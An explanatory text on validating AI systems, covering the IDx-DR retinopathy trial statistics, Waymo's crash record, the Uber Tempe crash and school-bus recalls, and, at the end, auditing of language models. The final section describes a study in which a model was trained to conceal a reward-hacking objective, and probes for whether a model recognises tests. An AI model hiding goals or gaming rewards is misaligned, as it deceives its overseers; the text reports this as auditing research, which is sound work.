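IDx, the company that developed the system, funded the trial, and some of the investigators worked for it. An outside contractor therefore locked the software before the trial began and kept the images and results from the company until the data were final. The investigators had also fixed their targets in advance, after discussing them with the FDA:

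| Measure | Value to rule out | Value expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 75% | 85% | 173 of 198, or 87.4% |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 556 of 621, or 89.5% |

These 819 participants exclude 40 whom the Wisconsin readers could not grade and 33 for whom IDx-DR gave no result because their photographs were too poor. (The FDA's summary lists 38 in the second group.) Ten of the 33 had the disease. The product's instructions require clinics to refer such patients to a specialist if a retest is not possible, and patients who are referred are not missed. If a clinic sends them home instead, the system detects only 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83%. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated that sensitivity would fall to 80.7% in the worst case, where IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 ungraded participants.

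### Why 198 patients were enough

With x correct answers among n diseased patients, the measured sensitivity is p = x/n, and a simple 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 173 of 198, this gives 87.4% ± 4.6 percentage points. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate when p is close to 100%, gives 82.0% to 91.3%.

The interval excludes 75%, the value that the trial had to rule out. If the true sensitivity were 75%, a result this good would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. But the interval includes 85%, and if the true sensitivity were exactly 85%, the system would do at least this well about a fifth of the time. Abràmoff and colleagues describe 85% as an endpoint that the system exceeded. The measured sensitivity did exceed 85%, but the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity does. The evidence on specificity is stronger, since its interval of 86.9% to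 91.7% lies entirely above both values in the table.

A few hundred patients were enough because the margin of error only had to be small compared with the 12-point gap between 87% and 75%. At a sensitivity of 87%, a 5-point margin requires about 174 diseased patients, and a 1-point margin requires about 4,300. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the 3/n rule would require about 30,000 diseased patients without a miss.

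Several facts make a miss rate of one in eight tolerable. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative is no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. The cases IDx-DR missed were mostly mild. It detected every patient at level 43 or above on that scale, where disease started at level 35. Of its 25 misses, 24 were at the lowest level that counted as disease, and the other had swelling near the centre of the retina.

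The FDA also relied on repeat screening, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly. If a patient whose disease was missed comes back a year later, it will be easier to detect. Repeating the test immediately would help little, because IDx-DR's errors, like the stop-sign detector's, are probably correlated, so it would probably miss the same patient again the next day. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 participants ten times each, using two cameras of the same model, and IDx-DR gave 23 of them the same answer every time.

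### White-box evidence in the application

The company also gave the FDA some evidence about the software itself. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists a hazard analysis, requirements traced through the design, a full description of the algorithms, and tests at unit, integration and system level. A regulator would expect roughly the same for conventional software. The FDA's conditions for this type of device do not mention training data, which aviation regulators want to examine. The evidence that IDx-DR's answers are usually right came from the trial.

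Results on stored images would have been a poor substitute for the trial. An almost identical version of the system had missed 3% of cases on a laboratory dataset (a sensitivity of 97%), but the trial version missed about 13% in the clinics, roughly four times the laboratory rate. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's stricter reference standard, its novice photographers, and its recruitment of patients before anyone knew who had the disease.

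### Patients and cameras outside the trial

The trial's figures apply to people like its participants. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same elsewhere, the meaning of a result changes with the proportion of patients who have the disease. In the trial it was about 24%, partly because the investigators recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The second row of this table assumes a clinic where it is 10%:

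| Share of patients with the disease | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (the trial) | 73% | 96% |
| 10% | 48% | 98% |

At the second clinic, more than half of the patients referred to a specialist would not need to go.

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or age on sensitivity, but this is weak evidence for small groups. The analysis included only 12 Asian participants, of whom about three would have had the disease if they were typical of the trial. The 231 Black participants would likewise have included about 56 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. IDx-DR detected all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe form, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%.

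The investigators argued from the system's structure that it should work across ethnic groups, because its detectors search for lesions that are the same in everyone. This white-box argument is reasonable but incomplete. The colour of the retina behind the lesions varies between people, and only testing on more patients can show whether a different background makes the same lesion harder to detect.

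A test also covers only what the testers chose to measure. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. It was not designed to flag this sign, and its instructions include a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlarged cups.

The FDA limited the authorisation to one camera model, the Topcon NW400. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, in which the company, now called Digital Diagnostics, tested an improved version of the system with a cheaper handheld camera. The handheld camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, so the earlier results might not apply to it.

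### Evidence from later use

The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. The company also accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnoses, which gives it a financial reason to keep errors low.

Automated screening can also get more patients examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Higher completion matters because a test with 87% sensitivity that everybody takes detects more disease than a perfectly sensitive test that half the patients skip.

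Neither figure measures how many cases IDx-DR misses in routine use. Clinics normally send only patients with positive or missing results to a specialist, so false negatives are hard to count. Counting them would require giving the reference examination to a sample of patients the system had cleared. Testers of EyeArt, a rival system, avoided this difficulty by using 30,405 consecutive screenings from England's national programme, where people grade the images anyway. EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. This isn't directly comparable with IDx-DR's 87.4%, because the reference standards differ.

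Trials like IDx-DR's have become a model for other developers. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of another rival, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

### Approving changes in advance

Strictly, a trial applies only to the version it tested, but repeating it for every update would be slow. For version 2.3 of IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company instead re-analysed data from 850 participants in the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Re-analysis is a fair way to check that an update has not made the system worse, but the subgroups are still as small as before, and the data become less useful with each reuse, as Xwing's held-back images would.

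A predetermined change control plan lets a company get future changes approved along with the original device. The 2018 authorisation already included a simpler protocol that defined how large a change had to be to require a new application. Congress gave change control plans a legal basis in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It keeps the three parts that the agency set out in the December 2024 version:

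- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the company expects to make it, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users will learn of the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

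Permitted changes can include retraining on new data, accepting images from other camera models, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it is already authorised for. They must stay within the device's intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a retinopathy detector into a glaucoma detector. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If a company makes a significant change the plan does not cover, or the new version fails its tests, it probably has to submit a new application before releasing the change. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

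Suppose a company wants to add a second camera. Its plan might require it to photograph 200 new patients with retinopathy and 600 without, using both cameras, and to release the update only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80%. The new version would then need to detect retinopathy in at least 172 of the 200 patients who have it, or 86%.

If a plan allowed each version's sensitivity to be up to 2 percentage points lower than the last version's, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. A plan should also limit retries of a failed test or require new patients for each retry.

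Change control plans are still mostly black-box because the pass marks concern performance, but they also require the company to document its data and retraining. The FDA proposed broader recommendations for a device's whole life in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

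By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, most entered the market because the agency found them "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, a route that does not always involve a new trial. Some critics want the FDA to have new powers to monitor devices after authorisation, while others think its existing powers are sufficient.

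### Whether doctors need to see inside the model

One argument for accepting a black box in medicine is that doctors already use drugs without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand lithium, which stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that this was wrong. On this view, a regulator should ask for careful tests of a specific use and restrict the system to that use, whether or not anyone can explain how the system works.

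IDx-DR fits this argument well because it has one narrow task, a strong reference standard and a prospective trial. The comparison with drugs is weaker after approval. A batch of aspirin contains the same molecule as the batch in the trial, whereas a software update or a new camera can change what a diagnostic system does. A patient may notice that a painkiller has failed but miss a diagnostic error, because early retinopathy often has no symptoms. Demonstrated accuracy can therefore justify the first authorisation, but the evidence remains convincing only with change control and monitoring.

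Accuracy can also mislead when the test measures the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths accurately but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered them. IDx-DR avoids this problem because the Wisconsin readers graded the disease itself, not an outcome that depended on treatment.

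Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors with individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. A heatmap might highlight a red spot on the retina without showing whether the network had treated it as bleeding or as dirt on the lens. The clinic staff who use IDx-DR are not eye specialists and could rarely judge such an explanation. Their only decision is whether to refer the patient, and the trial measured how often that decision would be right.

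Knowledge of the internals is more useful to the developers. IDx-DR had a higher specificity in patients over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because a membrane on the retina often reflects light in younger people, and the system can mistake the reflections for fatty deposits. Because the system has a separate detector for these deposits, its developers know which part to examine and what training images to add. The trial alone would have shown only that younger patients received more false alarms.

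Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explain black boxes after the fact. She says interpretable models are often just as accurate. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretable systems, against the charge that preferring them at the expense of accuracy could be a "lethal prejudice".

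IDx-DR only partly meets Rudin's demand for interpretability. A reviewer can see which lesions the detectors reported and compare them with the photograph, but most of the detectors are themselves neural networks, and the clinic receives only the final answer. The trial doesn't show whether a fully interpretable system would have done as well, because it did not include one. If one matched IDx-DR's accuracy in the same kind of trial, it would be the better choice, since its developers could find and correct faults more easily. If it were less accurate, the harm would be measurable. For example, if its sensitivity were 5 percentage points lower, it would miss another 50 of every 1,000 patients with the disease.

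## Driverless cars judged by road miles and crash investigations

A few hundred patients were enough to test IDx-DR because clinics could tolerate one missed case in eight. Fatal car crashes are so rare that a comparable trial of a driverless car would take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about that far without a human driver, which gives analysts a long black-box record of a complete system. Investigators have also examined how two driving systems failed in individual incidents and found faults that crash rates would not have revealed.

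### Miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US death rate they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the 3/n rule, with each mile as a trial, showing parity at 95% confidence takes a distance without a death of

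n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing parity with human drivers. A count of k deaths has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√k, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars' release.

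Their calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it starts driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, a co-author of a reply to them objects that nobody would develop such a car without extensive precautions. The more realistic question is how much the miles add to the confidence those precautions justify.

For example, suppose engineers give a 90% chance that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to about 1.4%. If they had started with even odds, it would still be 11%. The result depends heavily on the earlier evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini found for software in general.

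Companies can also expand in stages, using safe miles from a small fleet to justify a larger one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who argue that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable. They propose a statistical method for limiting the risk at each stage, because the early claims may be wrong.

### Waymo's record on injuries

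By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
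| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals here account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the benchmark as exact. They show that random variation cannot explain the reductions, so the main uncertainty is whether the benchmark is a fair comparison.

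Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It adjusts the injury benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

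The choice of city matters more. Waymo's rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Even against the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be 66% lower.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest data show the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. The reduction for rear-end collisions is only 48%.

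An independent study supports the general result. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 59% to 75%, and depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

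Another objection is that average human drivers include people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re therefore compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with claims for newer cars as well as for all cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. Nobody has a similarly good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

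There is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than average human driving in these places. The evidence does not extend to snow, which is rare in all five areas, or to freeways, where Waymo has limited mileage. The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

### Deaths and software updates

The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their figure applies only if nobody dies over those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Waymo did not cause the crash, but comparisons that ignore fault have to include it.

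At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of about three deaths over Waymo's distance, but by chance they would cause one or none about a fifth of the time. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths, and reports them only in combined categories such as serious injury or death.

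A large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely but does not guarantee it. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because this test covers only crashes that humans have had, it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

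Software updates weaken the evidence further, because the 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them to gain statistical power and points out that recent miles dominate the total. The pooled data is a fair basis for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it is less useful for judging the version now on the road.

Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's cars covered about 15 million miles a month, so a version used for 11 weeks would drive about 39 million miles. If that version doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have about 52 instead of 26, but the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. An analyst who looked at that version separately would probably notice the change. Separate analysis would not work for deaths, because human drivers would cause fewer than one in that distance.

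Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria before release, and sets out the reasoning in a safety case, its term for an assurance case. It does not use the crash statistics for this decision, but the road record later serves as a check on whether the process works.

### The Tempe crash from the inside

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a human operator. Uber's fleet had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

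Investigators used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had interpreted the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
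| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to produce a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

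At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane on that road. Software that repeatedly assumed a stationary object would always predict that the lane ahead was clear, whereas software that kept the earlier positions could have projected the person's movement into the car's path.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its braking was limited to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph. At that speed it would cover 28 metres in 1.4 seconds, so it could not have stopped in time even if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Uber had also programmed the car to suppress emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, the car was to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Because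 it could no longer do so, the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

Testing each part separately could have missed the main fault, which appeared when unstable labels from the classifier reached a path predictor that depended on stable ones. A test of the classifier would have shown that its labels were unstable, but not how much this mattered. The path predictor might have passed a test with correct labels, because it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if the label stayed the same.

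An integration test could have exposed this fault without a car or a camera. Engineers could have given the predictor a simulated object crossing the road at walking speed, changed its label every half-second, and checked that the predicted path still continued across the road. A closed-loop track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle could have exposed both this fault and the braking rule. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran such a test on a standard Volvo of the same model, and Volvo's own emergency braking avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

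Uber had switched that braking system off while its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.

Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and included other improvements. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Because the replay covers only the case that prompted the changes, it does not show how reliably the new version would handle others.

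The car reported no sensor or system failure. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered them on the road. This was a failure of validation, because the software worked as its designers intended, but the design was inadequate. The NTSB also placed much of the responsibility on Uber's safety culture and supervision. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and would probably have had time to prevent the collision or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier.

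### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta. These incidents did not cause crashes, so they do not appear in the comparison with human drivers, however many miles it covers.

In a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo said its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles. This suggests that a rule against blocking vehicles may have competed with the rule about waiting for school buses. The recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 up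 to, but not including, the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

To expose this fault, a test has to continue until the children have boarded, with other traffic moving around the bus, and check that the car stays still until the bus stops signalling. A test that ended once the car had recognised the bus and stopped would have missed it. Repeating the full test before every release could also catch an update that breaks behaviour that used to be correct.

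Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo updated its cars on 17 November and believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

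Testing the software alone would have been too narrow here, because the system also included the remote assistant. A suitable system test would measure how often assistants answer such questions wrongly, and would give the car deliberately wrong answers to see whether it checks them against its own cameras. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but that finding concerns the process and does not establish an upper limit on how often assistants make mistakes.

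Five human drivers also passed the bus, which shows why "better than human drivers" can be a low standard for a specific legal duty. Nobody has counted how many drivers of either kind stop correctly, so this incident is not evidence that people do worse than Waymo.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. School authorities had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

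Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation. By the 3/n rule, showing that the cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation. The NTSB is still investigating the cause of the Austin incidents.

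### One network from sensors to driving actions

Investigators could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's system was modular. Separate parts classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movement, and each left a record that people could compare with what had happened. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering and braking commands. If such a car failed to brake, its records might contain only the camera images and the command to keep going.

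Engineers can still test an end-to-end network as a black box. They can move the pedestrian in a recorded scene, run the network again and see whether the car brakes. But the network may have no labels or object histories to inspect, so engineers may be unable to check intermediate requirements, such as keeping an object's history when its label changes. They also can't set separate error limits for detection and prediction, as engineers did for the stop-sign detector, so more of the safety argument depends on tests of the whole car.

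The Tempe crash also illustrates a weakness of modular design. A hand-written rule discarded the woman's tracking history at the boundary between two parts of the software. That boundary helped cause the fault, although it also made the fault easy to find later. A network trained as a whole could learn to use all the earlier images, however it classified the object.

Developers have tried to keep some of the advantages of both end-to-end networks and systems whose intermediate steps can be inspected. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a single network that turns camera images into driving commands but can also output a three-dimensional map of occupied space and explanations in words. In December 2025, Waymo described a model that is trained as a whole but still produces explicit lists of objects and road features. A separate layer in the car checks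 the paths the model proposes. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its end-to-end system would run alongside a conventional one, with another component to select which one to rely on.

An extra output can show a pedestrian on a screen even if the part of the network that drives the car has ignored her. To rely on this output as evidence, engineers would have to show that the driving decision depends on what it shows, for instance by changing the network's internal representation of the pedestrian and checking that the planned path changes too. A separate checker avoids this problem because it can block a dangerous path regardless of how the network produced it. However, if the checker gets its list of objects from the same network, it will miss any pedestrian the network fails to detect. As with TaxiNet's monitors, its value depends on how independent it is and how many dangerous situations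 it catches.

### Safety cases, audits and reports from the road

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a developer to write a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its learned components, maintenance and human support. It lists hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment of the safety case, but does not prescribe a design or road tests with pass marks. The approach can accommodate an end-to-end network, though the developer has to find other evidence for whatever it cannot inspect.

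The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. For a claim that the car waits for school buses, the indicator could be the number of times it leaves too early. Each early departure would count as evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, wrote that Waymo's recall had not completely fixed the problem and that he expected the final investigation report to take 12 to 24 months.

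The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving that combines several kinds of evidence. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which authorities or their agents audit, and a safety case for the vehicle. Assessors check the safety case against simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must monitor it and report safety problems. An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, uses a similar combination for cars that keep their lane on motorways.

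The forum's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote planned for June. UN vehicle regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so if adopted in June, this one would do so in about January 2027 at the earliest. Countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those in the European Union, would apply it as a UN regulation. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

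Track tests and simulation can reject a poor system quickly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system showed only six of the 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system that passed such tests could still have a much higher death rate than human drivers. But a set of tests that included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would have challenged Uber's software before it reached Tempe.

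At the time of that crash, safety self-assessments were voluntary in the United States, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the self-assessments, and that Arizona have experts review applications.

In-service reporting depends on companies disclosing how far their cars drive. IIHS points out that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

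## Large language models tested by behaviour and by internals

A large language model is a network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and often let it run programs and use websites. The same model may draft letters, answer medical questions and repair software, so it has no bounded operational design domain like SMIRK's rural road. Nobody has a full specification of its correct outputs, whereas engineers had one for ACAS Xu at the grid points of its table.

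Testers can still use falsification on a particular requirement, such as never attacking computers outside the assigned task. Estimating how often violations occur is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and nobody knows how likely each one is in use, because people keep finding new tasks. A measured failure rate therefore applies only to the mix of prompts the testers chose. Having the weights allows other kinds of test, but does not by itself solve this problem.

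### Degrees of access

In 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could generally do little more than send queries and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made an early case that this was too little. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it makes possible |
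|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal representations, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and on decisions made in development |

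The information in the last row resembles the evidence that aviation regulators want under learning assurance. An auditor can have either this information or the model's weights without the other.

Casper and colleagues explain that gradients make the search for failures more efficient. Gradients measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker can move directly towards a failure instead of guessing. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can bring back harmful abilities that the developer suppressed and that ordinary queries may miss.

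Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Proposed remedies include an interface that runs the auditor's methods on the developer's own servers, and having auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Queries show how a system behaves in practice, and they work regardless of the system's internals. Casper and colleagues could accept this, since they argue only that queries are not enough. It is still unclear how much auditors gain from stronger access, which depends on the tools they have for using it.

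### Probes and steering

An auditor who queries a chatbot can find examples of it pandering to its users' politics but cannot rule pandering out. Casper and colleagues suggest examining the model's activations after users describe themselves as conservative or liberal. If no classifier could use the activations to distinguish the two groups, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

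A linear probe is a simple classifier of this kind. The auditor records the activations h at one layer of the network for many labelled prompts, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for one group and low for the other. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. For example, let a probe for "this prompt is a test" use only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2, which the probe converts to 88%. A prompt with activations (0.5, 1) scores −1, or 27%.

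Activation steering changes the activations while the model is running. The auditor finds a direction v by subtracting the average activations for one group of prompts from the average for another, then adds or subtracts a multiple of v. If the averages in the example were (2, 1) for tests and (0.5, 1) for ordinary use, v would be (1.5, 0). Subtracting v from the activations of the first prompt gives (0.5, 1), so the probe's probability falls from 88% to 27%. The auditor then checks whether the model's answer has changed too.

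An accurate probe shows that the model's activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing the activations affects the output, although a large change may also disturb more than the property under study.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

To compare auditing tools fairly, researchers need a model with a known fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores instead of doing the task well, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

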